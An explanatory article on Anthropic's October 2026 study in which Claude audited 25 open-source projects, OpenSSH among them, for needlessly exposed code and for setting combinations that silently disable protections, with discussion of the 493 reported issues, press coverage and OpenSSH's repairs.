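# Claude's 493 Findings in 25 Open-Source Projects: Anthropic's Attack Surface Study of October 2026

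## What Anthropic reported and the ideas behind it

On 20 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, by Chris Rohlf, a security engineer on its Frontier Red Team. The team studies what Anthropic's most capable models can do in computer security and similar fields. It used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to examine 25 open-source projects (programs whose source code anyone may read), and Claude reported 493 issues. One of the projects was OpenSSH, which people use to log in securely to distant computers. In response, its maintainers, who accept changes to its code, had already moved certain checks in two releases, in August and October 2026, so that strangers can reach less of the server program. OpenSSH (2026) credits Rohlf by name in the notes for the August release.

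In this study, an issue is most often a place where a program exposes code unnecessarily, or where a protection is weaker than the person relying on it would expect. This is a broader category than "security hole", and some of the press coverage missed the difference. The Next Web ran Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026) under a headline about 493 flaws, though the article mostly uses the word "issues". The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *ClaudeがOpenSSHなど25のOSSを解析、493件のセキュリティ問題を発見* (2026), repeats Anthropic's caution that an attacker could not immediately exploit many of the issues in isolation.

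### What a stranger can reach

A small accountancy firm might keep its clients' files on one computer. So that staff can log in from home, the computer runs sshd, the OpenSSH server program, which listens for connections from the internet. An employee's laptop can connect to it, but so can anyone else's computer, including automated scanners that try one internet address after another all day. When a connection first arrives, sshd cannot tell whether it comes from an employee.

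Authentication is the step in which the program establishes who is connecting, for instance by a password or a cryptographic key that only the employee holds. Security engineers call everything before that point pre-authentication. It often lasts well under a second, but during that time sshd has to handle data from unidentified people.

Some of that data is complicated. An employee who logs in with a key sends sshd the public half of it as a run of bytes. Before sshd can use the key, some code has to work out which bytes name the key's type, how long each number in it is and where the key ends. Code that turns incoming data into a structure the program can use is called a parser. Security engineers tend to distrust parsers because the sender chooses the bytes. If the length given for a number is greater than the number's actual length, a badly written parser may read past the end of the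 key into unrelated memory.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acted on the same suspicion in an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They had Claude grade each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Their examples of a 5 were a file that parses raw data from the internet and a file that handles user authentication, and the login code of sshd does both.

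A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Many bugs can't be used that way. OpenSSH's August release, version 10.5, fixed a memory error in a key-making tool, and the maintainers noted that nobody could have triggered it outside a test set-up. The same release fixed a more serious flaw in the "restrict" option, which an administrator can add to a person's key to limit what anyone logging in with it can do. The option failed to block tunnels, which are network connections routed through the server. If the accountancy firm had given an outside bookkeeper a restricted key, the bookkeeper might still have been able to open a tunnel into the office network.

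But the bookkeeper could have done so only if the firm had turned tunnels on, because sshd comes with them off. Like most server programs, sshd reads its settings from a file and uses built-in values for any the administrator hasn't set. Those built-in values are called the default configuration. They matter a great deal because a busy firm with no security staff may never change them.

Whether code is reachable depends on who is trying to reach it and how the software is configured. A person with a valid key could reach the faulty tunnel code if the firm had enabled tunnels. A stranger could not reach it at all, and the bookkeeper could not reach it with the default settings. The attack surface of the firm's server is all the code that an outsider's input can reach: the code that accepts connections and agrees on encryption, the parsers for keys, and the login check. Attack surface reduction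 means removing code from that set, or restricting access to it, wherever the firm does not need it to be exposed.

Mynavi News gives Anthropic's explanation of why even well-kept programs often have a good deal to remove. Software developed over many years accumulates features and dependencies (other people's code that it relies on), and parts that nobody needs any longer remain reachable from outside. It is clear who wants a feature added, but less clear who should notice ten years later that outsiders can still reach it.

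### The argument for closing code off

Anthropic's earlier security work looked for individual vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability in a program and return a bug report with a working demonstration, and Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown flaws from a few weeks of this work. In the October study, Claude's task was instead to map the code that a given person can reach and identify any that has no reason to be there.

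Rohlf's case for the change of task begins with the flaws that remain unknown after a repair. If the accountancy firm installs a new release that fixes a critical flaw in sshd, it is safe from that flaw, but neither the firm nor the maintainers know how many others remain. According to TechRadar's *Claude flagged nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic considers it perhaps impossible to measure how many unknown vulnerabilities a codebase contains. The "restrict" keyword shows how a related flaw can remain after a fix. In August, OpenSSH 10.5 fixed the keyword's failure to block tunnels. In the notes for version 10.6, released on 6 October, OpenSSH (2026) lists another fix for the same keyword and the same tunnels, and says this was a separate problem.

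(The example also suggests that Rohlf overstates the point a little. Rohlf writes that fixing even a critical vulnerability "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain", yet a flaw in one feature seems a decent reason to look harder at that feature. The argument can do with less: a repair puts no upper limit on the number of flaws left.)

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published twelve days before Rohlf's post, reports that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them. This backlog illustrates Rohlf's point that finding and fixing vulnerabilities one at a time scales poorly. After review, somebody must still write a fix for each real flaw, the maintainers must release it, and the accountancy firm must install it.

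Rohlf's next step relies on the fact that the severity of a flaw depends on who can reach it. If the parser for an obscure key type that nobody at the firm uses has a memory error, and sshd parses every key that arrives, then anyone on the internet can try to exploit the error. But if sshd first checks the key's type against its allow list, the list of types that the configuration permits, and rejects the key if its type is missing, a stranger's key never reaches the faulty parser. The error is still in the program, but it is no longer exposed to the whole internet.

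A check like this, which input must pass before a piece of code runs, is called a gate. Gates are attractive because they work the same way whether the code behind them contains one error, twenty or none, and the person who installs the gate need not know which. TechRadar quotes Anthropic as saying that a defender who cuts needless exposure lowers the risk from all the unknown vulnerabilities in that code at once. Those vulnerabilities include any that attackers have already found and are quietly using. A gate may block an attack on a flaw that no defender has heard of and that the firm therefore cannot patch.

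OpenSSH's maintainers give a reason to take that last possibility seriously. In the notes for both releases, they write that they have seen an unrelated researcher find several security bugs that had first been identified with AI tools. They infer that adversaries, who do not report what they find, can probably discover the same bugs. The maintainers responded by issuing releases more often, which shortens how long a known flaw stays open but does nothing about flaws that no maintainer knows of. Rohlf's proposal would help with those unknown flaws if it works as described.

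From these two steps Rohlf concludes that defenders can make software safer without finding a single vulnerability. Instead, they have to decide whether a person who has not logged in ever needs a given piece of code. They can usually do this if they have the code and the settings and some understanding of what the server is for. This is often easier than looking for mistakes, since proving that several thousand lines of parsing code contain none is close to hopeless.

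This approach has limits, and some follow from Rohlf's wording, which covers only what a deployment "doesn't need to expose". The firm's staff still have to log in, so the code that reads and verifies a permitted key must stay open to strangers, and any flaws in it still have to be found and fixed. A gate is also more code, and its author can put it in the wrong place or leave a way round it, which is why OpenSSH's maintainers needed a second round of changes. Rohlf objects to relying only on the hunt for individual vulnerabilities, and Anthropic is working to build the new technique into OSS Scanner, the free vulnerability-finding service it launched that same month. TechRadar's summary, that in Anthropic's view this hunt "will get us nowhere", goes well beyond the post.

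The reasoning doesn't show how much safer the firm becomes. That depends on how many flaws were in the code the gate closed off, and Anthropic says nobody can count those. If the parser for the exotic key type had no flaws, the gate only insured the firm against possible ones. The reasoning does support the claim that risk should fall, or at worst stay level, provided the gate itself introduces no new flaw.

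### Three kinds of exposure

Whether exposure is needless depends on what a program is for, so the same parser could be appropriate in one program and unnecessary in another. Constantin reports that Anthropic sorted the 25 projects into public services open to anyone, gated services that require a login, and private tools that operators run in their own environment. A public website has to accept input from strangers to be useful. A gated service like the accountancy firm's sshd should do as little as possible for a stranger beyond handling the login. For a private tool, any route in from the open internet is suspicious.

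The study therefore looked for three kinds of exposure, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* describes. One is code that outsiders can reach under the default settings although it serves no intended purpose there. At the firm, this would be a feature that the administrator has never turned on but whose code still runs when the right kind of data arrives. In OpenSSH, the server, sshd, had an experimental signature algorithm called ML-DSA-44, designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm was off by default, which most administrators would take to mean that its code does not run, but sshd would still parse a key of that type from someone who had not logged in, and only then reject it.

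Another kind, a configuration interaction, occurs when two settings that may each be sensible alone weaken a protection when an administrator uses both. A recent bug in OpenSSH was similar, though it involved two features of a program rather than two settings, and an outside researcher reported it, not Anthropic. The bug concerned the agent, a helper program that holds an employee's keys on the laptop and can let a program on a distant server use them. The employee can lock the agent before leaving the desk. Help Net Security's *Locking your ssh-agent exposed local-only keys until OpenSSH 10.5* (2026) explains that a locked agent also refused the message identifying a connection as coming from elsewhere, so distant requests could later be treated as local. Locking the agent and distinguishing local from distant requests were both sound precautions, but together they left an employee who locked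 the agent worse off than one who did not.

Combinations of settings are hard for people to check because there are so many. A program with 100 settings has 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), not counting larger combinations or the different values each setting can take. Documentation mostly describes settings one at a time, so an administrator who reads every entry carefully can still get no warning of what two settings do together.

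The remaining kind is complex or security-sensitive code that runs before an appropriate check. The check is often authentication, but Help Net Security describes two others in its account of the study. One is an action by the user, such as agreeing to open a file before the program processes its contents. The other is a change of state in a protocol, the agreed sequence of messages between two computers, where some messages should have no effect until an earlier stage is complete.

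With this kind of exposure, the code may well be necessary, but it runs too early. The firm's sshd has to parse its employees' keys at some point. It has no reason to parse a key before checking whether the configuration allows that type. OpenSSH did roughly that before August. The fix can be small, since moving a check earlier takes no feature away from anyone entitled to use it. The ML-DSA-44 code is an example of both this kind of exposure and needless default exposure, because it served no purpose under the default settings and ran because the check came too late.

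## The count of 493 issues in 25 projects

For the October study, Claude examined more than five million lines of code in 25 projects written in C, C++, Java, PHP and Python. It also listed more than 17,000 configuration options and found that 3,842 of them involved a security control. Constantin and TechRadar give these figures. Rohlf calls the published data a preview of initial research, so a fuller account may follow.

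The mixture of languages affects how much an exposure matters. In C or C++, a parser that trusts a false length can read or overwrite unrelated memory. Java, PHP and Python normally check lengths while the program runs, so the same mistake tends to end in an error message. (Exposed code in those languages has dangers of its own, such as passing a stranger's text to a database as a command.)

If the 17,000 listed options were spread evenly, each project would have 680, which make 230,860 possible pairs. About 154 of the 680 would be security-relevant, and those make only 11,781 pairs. But a harmful pair can include an option that seems unrelated to security. If Claude had to consider every pair with at least one security-relevant option, it would face nearly 93,000 pairs in an average project. The press accounts don't report how many combinations Claude tried, so the share that were harmful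 can't be calculated from them.

They also don't explain how Anthropic picked the projects. Constantin calls them widely used and TechRadar calls them major, but thousands of projects fit those descriptions. Help Net Security, TechRadar and Mynavi News identify the model only as "Claude", and Constantin refers to "Claude models". Anthropic's models differ a good deal in skill, so a stronger or weaker one might have reported a different number of issues in the same code.

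### The eleven projects that require a login

Eleven of the 25 projects were gated services like the accountancy firm's sshd, and the other 14 were public services or private tools. A chart in Anthropic's post breaks the issues down by category and technique, but the press accounts mostly repeat a handful of totals:

| Count | What Claude counted | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 493 | All issues | 25 |
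| 93 | Unneeded code that strangers can reach before login, under the default configuration | 11 gated |
| 37 | Places where code runs, or saves information, before login | 11 gated |
| 61 | Combinations of settings that weaken a login control | 11 gated |
| 162 | Security-sensitive combinations that the software accepts without an error or warning | 25 |

The three counts for the gated projects add up to 191, or 39% of all the issues, but that total is correct only if each issue appears in just one row. OpenSSH's ML-DSA-44 code could appear in two rows because it is an example of two kinds of exposure. If Anthropic counted such cases twice, the gated projects had fewer than 191 separate issues.

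The three counts leave out issues that arise only after login, such as when an outside bookkeeper with a valid but restricted key can do more than the firm intended. Gated services can have such issues, so the 302 issues left after subtracting 191 from 493 may not all belong to the remaining 14 projects.

The 61 weakening combinations are probably part of the 162, but this is less certain. Help Net Security and TechRadar both present the 162 as a total for all the projects, and Constantin describes the 61 as having weakened a control "silently", which fits a list of combinations that drew no warning. However, Mynavi News introduces the 162 with a Japanese word for "also", as if they were additional to the 61. Help Net Security also reports that no documentation explained the combined effect of the 162, a condition some of the 61 may not have met. Adding the two numbers could therefore count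 as many as 61 combinations twice.

The 162 include 94 that turned a protection off completely. If all 162 are among the 493, they make up about a third of the issues.

All 11 gated projects had some code that strangers could reach before login, although nobody had meant them to. This result doesn't depend on how Anthropic sorted its findings. If only three-quarters of gated services had this problem, the chance that 11 chosen at random would all have it would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. So if the 11 were a random sample, they would be good evidence that the problem is very common.

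Researchers rarely choose software at random, though. An engineer who wants to demonstrate a technique has reason to pick large, old programs with many settings, which probably have more unneeded code to find. But the study also included OpenSSH, which Anthropic regards as among the most thoroughly audited software in the world, according to Mynavi News. That makes it a poor choice for anyone looking for easy findings. The French site menow.fr sensibly cautions that the figures describe the projects Anthropic studied, and that Claude might not find as many problems in another application.

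### What the averages hide

The 493 issues average about 20 per project and about one per 10,000 lines of code. About 23% of the options were relevant to security. These figures indicate scale but are of little use to someone who runs one of the programs.

The issues may be very unevenly spread. If one sprawling program had 253 of them, the other 24 projects would average only ten each. The accountancy firm might run two or three programs of this sort, and it couldn't tell from the average for all 25 whether any of them was the sprawling one.

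The rate per line is also a poor measure of configuration interactions. It suits mistakes made while writing code, which tend to increase with the amount of code. A configuration interaction doesn't belong to any particular line, since the settings involved may be read in different files and each may work correctly alone. A project could also lower its rate without making anyone safer by adding 100,000 lines of harmless code.

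The issues also differ in size. One that Claude found in OpenSSH covers roughly 4,500 lines of ML-DSA-44 code that strangers could reach. Another issue might concern a single short function. A count of exposed lines could therefore rank the projects differently from a count of issues.

Other measures of attack surface have the same problem. Help Net Security's *OWASP's subtractive security project measures the attack paths you erased* (2026) describes the Path Erasure Rate, a score from a project that Christopher Frenz leads at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The score is the number of attack paths an organisation has removed divided by the number it could remove. Assessors must list the removable paths themselves, so two teams examining the same network can arrive at different totals.

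Frenz answers that the score can be useful without being exact. In his example, one change blocks five attack techniques on 1,000 machines, which removes 5,000 paths, and another blocks one technique on the same machines, which removes 1,000. The first change is clearly better, even if one team counts 998 machines and the other counts 1,001.

This is a fair defence when an organisation is choosing between two repairs and measures both the same way. It helps less with a total like 493, because two equally careful teams could disagree about what counts as one issue. One team might count an exposed feature once, while another might count each function that a stranger can reach inside it and end up with a total several times as large.

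### Issues, flaws and vulnerabilities

Claude had to make two kinds of judgement to count something as an issue. The first is factual, such as whether the code runs when a stranger connects, or whether the protection gets weaker when both settings are on. Claude can check this by running the program and recording which code it executes. The second is whether the deployment needs the exposure, which Claude can't establish from a recording. For example, an old login method that nobody at the accountancy firm uses may be the only one that works with another firm's equipment.

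Maintainers usually know best why a feature exists and who relies on it. OpenSSH's maintainers accepted changes to the order of its checks, which is good evidence that they considered the earlier exposure unnecessary. The accounts by Help Net Security, TechRadar and Mynavi News include no opinions from maintainers of the other 24 projects.

Neither judgement requires Claude to find a mistake in the exposed code. A flawless parser would still count as an issue if strangers could reach it for no good reason. Anthropic (2026) separately tracks the vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software on a public dashboard. It counts a bug as real even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because the affected code "isn't typically reachable", so the dashboard can include bugs that few attackers could get at. Neither total shows how much code belongs in both counts, which is the code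 an attacker would most like to find.

Anthropic said the findings in the 11 gated projects were not immediately exploitable on their own, according to Help Net Security. The caution in Mynavi News is broader but applies only to "many" of the issues, so neither version covers all 493. The qualifier "on their own" matters because an attacker who already knows of a memory error in an exposed parser can use the exposure at once.

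Press reports varied in how carefully they described the findings. The Next Web used "flaws" in its headline, while TechRadar's headline referred to nearly 500 "worrying" security issues and its article mentioned a "vulnerability" that had been in the code for 21 years. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, uses "issues" for the total and "weaknesses" for what led to the OpenSSH fixes. The article on menow.fr warns readers not to treat the 493 findings as a list of 493 critical vulnerabilities.

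"Issues" is the right word for the total, and "weaknesses" would also be acceptable. In a security headline, most readers will take "flaws" to mean vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit, and the published evidence doesn't show that most of the 493 are exploitable. "Flaws" is still defensible in everyday English, because a program that exposes code for no reason has a design flaw.

TechRadar uses the word "vulnerability" for one particular finding, in which two settings together caused a server that was supposed to require a certificate from every client to accept anyone. The finding fits the ordinary definition of the word, because an attacker who found a server with both settings could get past the certificate check without another bug. Only servers with that combination are affected. Some of the other issues may also fit the definition, but the press accounts don't give a number.

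### What a reader would need to judge the count

The vulnerability dashboard shows what Anthropic publishes about a different kind of finding. The table compares the dashboard's contents on 2 November 2026 with what Help Net Security, TechRadar and Mynavi News report about the 493 issues.

| Detail | Vulnerability dashboard | Press accounts of the 493 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Project names | Given once the disclosure window for a finding closes | OpenSSH only |
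| Results per project | Listed for the findings that Anthropic has revealed | At least one issue in each of the 11 gated projects |
| Severity | Up to three ratings per finding, from Claude, an outside firm and the maintainer | None |
| Error rate | Outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) | None |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | OpenSSH's case, but no total |
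| Fixed | 629 | OpenSSH's case, but no total |

If a program drops a protection without warning and its maintainers haven't yet dealt with the problem, naming it would show attackers which servers to try, so it makes sense to withhold some project names. The dashboard likewise names a project only after the time allowed for a private repair has run out.

Until then, Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding, a short code computed from its details. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the details haven't changed. The dashboard's ledger held 7,349 such entries on 2 November. Anthropic could also publish hashes of the 493 issues without exposing any of the projects.

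Severity totals wouldn't identify any project either. Anthropic published such totals for a much larger scan in an early update on Glasswing, a security programme it runs with partner organisations. It reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, and its model rated 6,202 of them, about 27%, as high or critical. Exposed code would be harder to rate. The danger of a needlessly exposed parser depends on flaws that nobody has found yet, so any rating would be partly a guess. Where two settings disable a protection, the effect is known, and a rating would be easier to defend.

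The missing error rate is a more serious gap. If Claude's findings in the October study were wrong as often as the vulnerability findings that outside firms reviewed, about 28 of the 493 would be mistaken, too few to change the overall result much. But those firms were checking whether bugs were real, and Claude's error rate could be lower or much higher when it judges whether a feature is needed.

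Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of AI companies, raised this kind of objection to an earlier Anthropic announcement. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she complained that the company gave neither false-positive rates nor any comparison with existing automated security tools. Anthropic's dashboard now addresses the first complaint for vulnerabilities. Judging by the press accounts, both are still fair questions about the 493 issues. Engineers had programs for tracing reachable code and checking configurations long before Claude, and it would be useful to know how many of the issues those programs would have caught.

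The number of changes that maintainers accepted might be the most informative figure. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to the impact of its vulnerability work than the number of confirmed bugs, though a slow one, because patches take a long time to write. The case for counting accepted changes is even stronger for attack surface, because a maintainer who closes off a piece of code has agreed that strangers could reach it and didn't need to. Help Net Security, TechRadar and Mynavi News report such a change for only one of the 25 projects, OpenSSH.

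## Settings that switch off a protection without warning

A configuration interaction can do harm even when the code has no flaw, whereas needlessly exposed code is dangerous only if it has one. If two settings at the accountancy firm together turn off the login check, strangers can get in even though the code behind each setting works as its author intended.

Programs accepted 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings without an error, a warning or any documentation. Of these, 94 (58%) disabled a protection that an administrator had asked for.

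Much less is public about the other 68. TechRadar mentions only "various inconsistencies and problems", while Mynavi News reports that the 162 include cases where a program's behaviour did not match its settings. Some of the 68 probably weakened a control without removing it. Others may be harmless, since a program can also be stricter than its settings suggest, which inconveniences users but does not let attackers in. So 94 is the right figure for lost protections. The 162 counts all combinations whose effect an administrator could not have looked up.

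### Deny rules that match nobody

Suppose a computer called scanner.example.net keeps trying to log in to the firm's server. The administrator writes a rule denying access to that name and expects the server to block it. But a colleague, perhaps years earlier, switched off reverse DNS lookups elsewhere in the settings.

Programs mostly use DNS, the internet's directory, to turn a name into a numerical address. A reverse lookup turns an address into a name. The server needs a reverse lookup to apply the new rule, because the rule contains a name and an incoming connection carries only an address, such as 203.0.113.7. Help Net Security explains that with lookups off, the server compared the name in the rule with the client's address. The two never match, so the server let the client in.

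Each setting is reasonable on its own. Names are easier to read than addresses, and a name can stay the same when its address changes. With lookups switched off, visitors don't have to wait while the server gets a name from another machine, and logins keep working if that machine is down.

If the rule had listed the only computers allowed in, the same mismatch would have locked everyone out, and the administrator would soon have heard about it. Engineers call this failing closed. The deny rule failed open, which means it let in the computers it was supposed to block, and their users had no reason to complain.

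Constantin reports that the pattern turned up independently in four unrelated projects, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. Each team may have written its access rules and its lookup setting as separate features, and using the address when no name is available may have seemed a natural fallback. That fallback works well in a log file, but in a deny rule it removes the protection.

The damage is probably modest in most cases. Blocking a computer by name is a weak defence even when it works, because its owner can connect from a different one, and a server that also requires a password will still require it. The risk is greater if any of the four projects has lookups off by default, which the press accounts don't report, because an administrator could then write a deny rule, change nothing else, and get no protection from it.

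### A certificate requirement that let everyone in

The other published example is more serious. A client certificate is a digital credential that an organisation installs on its computers, such as employees' laptops, and a server can refuse any computer without one. In one of the 25 projects, which Anthropic has not named, an administrator could set one option to require a certificate from every client and another to delay the check.

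According to Constantin, when both options were set, the second switched the client check off entirely, so a server set up for trusted clients only would accept anyone. Anyone using both would expect the server to check every client slightly later than usual, and the documentation did not mention that the check was switched off.

The accounts do not give a reason for the delay, but there are ordinary reasons to want one. For example, a server may need the client's request before it can determine how much proof to require.

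This failure admits the whole internet, unless the server also requires a password or some other proof of identity, whereas a failed deny rule readmits only the few computers on a list. The administrators affected are also probably careful, because handing out certificates takes work that few people do for a server they don't mind strangers using.

The conflict had been in the software for 21 years, since about 2005, though any particular server may have been open for less time. The accounts don't estimate how many servers used both options. If hardly any did, that would help explain why the problem lasted, and would also mean that it did limited harm.

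If Anthropic counted the hostname pattern once for each project, the two examples account for five of the 94 silently disabled controls. Only the totals are public for the other 89.

### Why people miss these cases

A project with the average number of security-relevant options, about 154, would have roughly 11,800 pairs of options to check. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need 196 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Checking groups of three would mean nearly 600,000 combinations.

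If all 162 combinations were pairs of security-relevant options, they would make up about one in 1,800 of the pairs in the 25 projects. At a minute per pair, the reviewer would find one about every 30 hours.

An experienced reviewer would skip most pairs because they seem plainly unrelated. The hostname case shows why this is risky. Switching off reverse lookups looks like a way to make logins faster, so a reviewer could miss that it also switches off a protection.

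Using the software doesn't reveal the problem either. At a firm with both certificate options set, employees' laptops would connect as they should, and only a visitor without a certificate would notice anything odd. Administrators naturally test that the people who need a service can use it, but to catch this failure they would also have to try connecting from a computer that the server should refuse. This test takes little effort and is worth repeating after every change to the settings.

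Printing the affected server's settings may not reveal the problem. A printout like the one "sshd -G" gives for an SSH server could list the certificate requirement as on, because the administrator did turn it on.

### Similar faults that others found

Three faults that OpenSSH's maintainers fixed in 2026 also left users with less protection than they had asked for. As far as the published accounts show, none came from Anthropic's study. But other people may have used AI to find them, since the maintainers say that many recent security reports were generated by AI models or prepared with their help.

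Locking the key-holding agent made remote requests look local. Help Net Security reports that someone at the far end of a forwarded connection could therefore add a hardware security token to the agent, which only a local user should be able to do. They could also use keys that the owner had restricted to one destination.

The "restrict" keyword did not cover tunnels for a different reason. It is meant to disable every kind of forwarding, but it covers only the kinds on a list that developers have to remember to extend when they add a new one.

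Tunnels seem to have been easy to forget. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.4 arrives with security fixes and a post-quantum signature option* describes a similar fix to DisableForwarding, a server-wide setting that is also meant to block all forwarding. Until version 10.4, it did not override a second setting that permitted tunnels, although the documentation said it would. The maintainers then fixed "restrict" in 10.5 and again in 10.6, so three successive releases corrected a catch-all setting that had failed to block tunnels.

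The third fault was in internal-sftp, sshd's built-in file-transfer service. Administrators can control it with a list of arguments after its name. The program dropped every argument after the ninth, so a security setting placed tenth had no effect. Few people write such long lists, and those who do are probably trying to control the service closely. They could have restored the protection by moving the setting up the list, but the program didn't warn them that it was off.

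A user's action caused the agent fault, and the length of a list caused the internal-sftp fault. Neither involves two conflicting options, so even a perfect count of such conflicts would miss both of these silently disabled controls.

A protection can also disappear when one program drops a check that another depends on. Root.cz's *Oprava v OpenSSL odkryla chybu v kontrole certifikátů nástroje curl* describes how this happened with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, the library that checks certificates for it. Some organisations are allowed to issue certificates only for certain websites. OpenSSL used to enforce that limit even when a certificate gave the website's name only in an older field. Version 4.1 stopped doing so, in line with the standards, but curl still accepted names from that field. It could therefore accept a certificate that the issuer was not allowed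 to issue.

Each program worked as its own logic required, but together they skipped a check. The danger was limited to certificates that traced back to a trusted authority and had no name in the modern field. The two projects disagreed about who was responsible. OpenSSL held that a program that checks names itself must do so properly. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, called the change a security regression because a check that had worked for years was no longer enough.

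### What research on misconfiguration has found

Researchers measured problems of this kind long before language models could read code. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations. Of these, 309 came from customers of a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source systems, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Mistakes in setting options made up 70.0% to 85.5% of the cases, depending on the system.

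Among those mistakes, between 12.2% and 29.7% came from values that were inconsistent with each other. The true share could be higher, because a misconfiguration enters a sample like this only after somebody notices it, and silently disabled controls are unusually hard to notice. The study also found that between 21.7% and 57.3% of misconfigurations involved something outside the system being studied, as the curl case did.

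In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argued against blaming administrators for bad settings, even though administrators write them. They built a tool called Spex that reads a program's source code and works out the rules its settings must obey, such as that a number must fall within a certain range or that one option works only while another is on. They then broke the rules on purpose and watched how the program reacted.

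Spex inferred about 3,800 rules for more than 2,500 options in a commercial storage system and six open-source servers. Breaking those rules exposed 743 bad reactions, such as crashes, hangs and silent failures. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of them (49%) by the time the paper appeared. This supports the paper's argument that developers could prevent much of the trouble, although the other 379 may include reactions that developers considered acceptable.

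Finding some of these problems may not take a model like Claude. In the certificate case, the requirement works only while the delay is off, which is the sort of dependency Spex looks for. A similar tool might have caught the conflict years ago if someone had run it on that project. It would have been less useful for judging whether a dependency matters to security, which requires some understanding of what the options are for.

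Another way to reduce interactions is to have fewer options. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues compared the options that software offers with those that people actually change. They used settings from thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of two open-source projects. By their guidelines, the storage system could lose 51.9% of its options with little effect on existing users. If the average project in Anthropic's study cut its 154 security-relevant options by the same share, 74 would remain, and the number of pairs would fall from about 11,800 to 2,700. (Security options may be harder to give up than others, so this is probably optimistic.)

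More recently, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can spot a bad configuration. In *Large Language Models as Configuration Validators*, they gave eight models examples of good and bad settings from ten open-source systems and had them judge new ones. The results were promising, but the models missed some types of error and were biased towards popular options. That bias would be a handicap in checking a pair of options so obscure that its effect went unnoticed for 21 years.

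The finding does not apply directly to Anthropic's study, because much stronger models have since replaced those eight and the task was different. Lian and colleagues' models judged particular settings, as an administrator's assistant might, whereas Claude examined the programs themselves for combinations of settings that would be harmful on any server that used them.

### What a repair costs existing users

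Help Net Security reports that the changes Claude proposes include making programs reject conflicting settings. This works well on a new server, because the administrator is there to correct the configuration file. But on an old server, a routine upgrade that adds this check may stop a service that has run for years. If that service is sshd on a distant machine, the administrator may have no other way in to fix it.

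The 10.4 release and the notes for version 10.6 by OpenSSH (2026) contain examples of several remedies, though not all of them deal with conflicting settings:

| Remedy | Example | Cost to existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to continue | On Linux, failing to turn on the features behind a protective sandbox is now a fatal error | Systems without those features need a build with the sandbox disabled |
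| Make the stricter setting win | DisableForwarding now overrides permission for tunnels | Anyone who had set both loses their tunnels |
| Switch off the risky feature | Two forwarding options no longer work on a few old systems | Users of those systems lose the options |
| Warn now and change later | An old way of copying files between two servers now prints a warning | Scripts keep working for a time, and so does the risky method |
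| Write a log message | The server records when a client's key agreement could not resist a quantum computer | Nothing breaks, but somebody has to read the log |
| Document the problem | A note explains that one login check has no effect after the server joins a Windows Active Directory | Nothing breaks, but only people who read the note benefit |

Documentation is the easiest of these and probably the weakest. OpenSSH's manual already advised against compressing connections that mix trusted and untrusted traffic, because compression can leak secrets from one to the other. In version 10.6, the maintainers disabled the part of the compression method that makes this possible anyway, which makes compression less effective for everyone who uses it. OpenSSL had also documented the change that unexpectedly affected curl, but Stenberg thought the consequences for other programs were not clear enough.

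Maintainers have good reason to hesitate before making stronger changes. Help Net Security's list of changes in OpenSSH 10.4 that could break existing set-ups includes even the use of capital letters in the output of "sshd -G", presumably because some people have scripts that read that output.

Maintainers can sometimes make a change less disruptive by keeping it narrow. OpenSSH 10.6 refuses usernames containing a dollar sign or a backslash on the command line, where they might come from an untrusted source, but still accepts them from a settings file.

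A long period of warnings would be a poor way to handle the certificate conflict. Attackers could learn from the warning which servers to try, while the servers of anyone who missed it stayed open. Making the delay work as intended would be better. Some clients without certificates might then lose access they had had for years, but the administrator had set the server to refuse them.

There are more ways to fix the hostname rules. A program could look up names whenever a rule needs them, but that would bring back the delays the administrator chose to avoid. It could also reject a hostname rule combined with a setting that forbids lookups, since both are in the file when it reads the settings. I expect few people would object to changing how a deny rule behaves if it has never matched anyone, though somebody may now need a computer that the rule should have blocked.

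## The changes made to OpenSSH

OpenSSH is the only one of the 25 projects whose repairs outsiders can follow from release to release. The repairs took three months, and the release that completed them also enabled the algorithm that had prompted them.

### An experimental signature scheme

OpenSSH 10.4 came out on 6 July 2026 with experimental support for a new signature scheme. Help Net Security reports that the scheme pairs ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, an older algorithm that many people use for their login keys. A large enough quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures. ML-DSA-44 should resist such a machine, but researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it because it is much newer. The scheme combines the two into one signature, so a forger would have to defeat both.

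The scheme was off by default. To try it, an administrator had to add it to the server's lists of permitted algorithms and generate new keys. But strangers could reach its roughly 4,500 lines of code even when it was off, because sshd checked a key's type too late. Mynavi News reports that Claude found the exposure in version 10.4.

Help Net Security adds that strangers could reach the code even when administrators had explicitly excluded the algorithm, ML-DSA-44. That is worse than the code being reachable by default, because these administrators had deliberately chosen to disable the algorithm.

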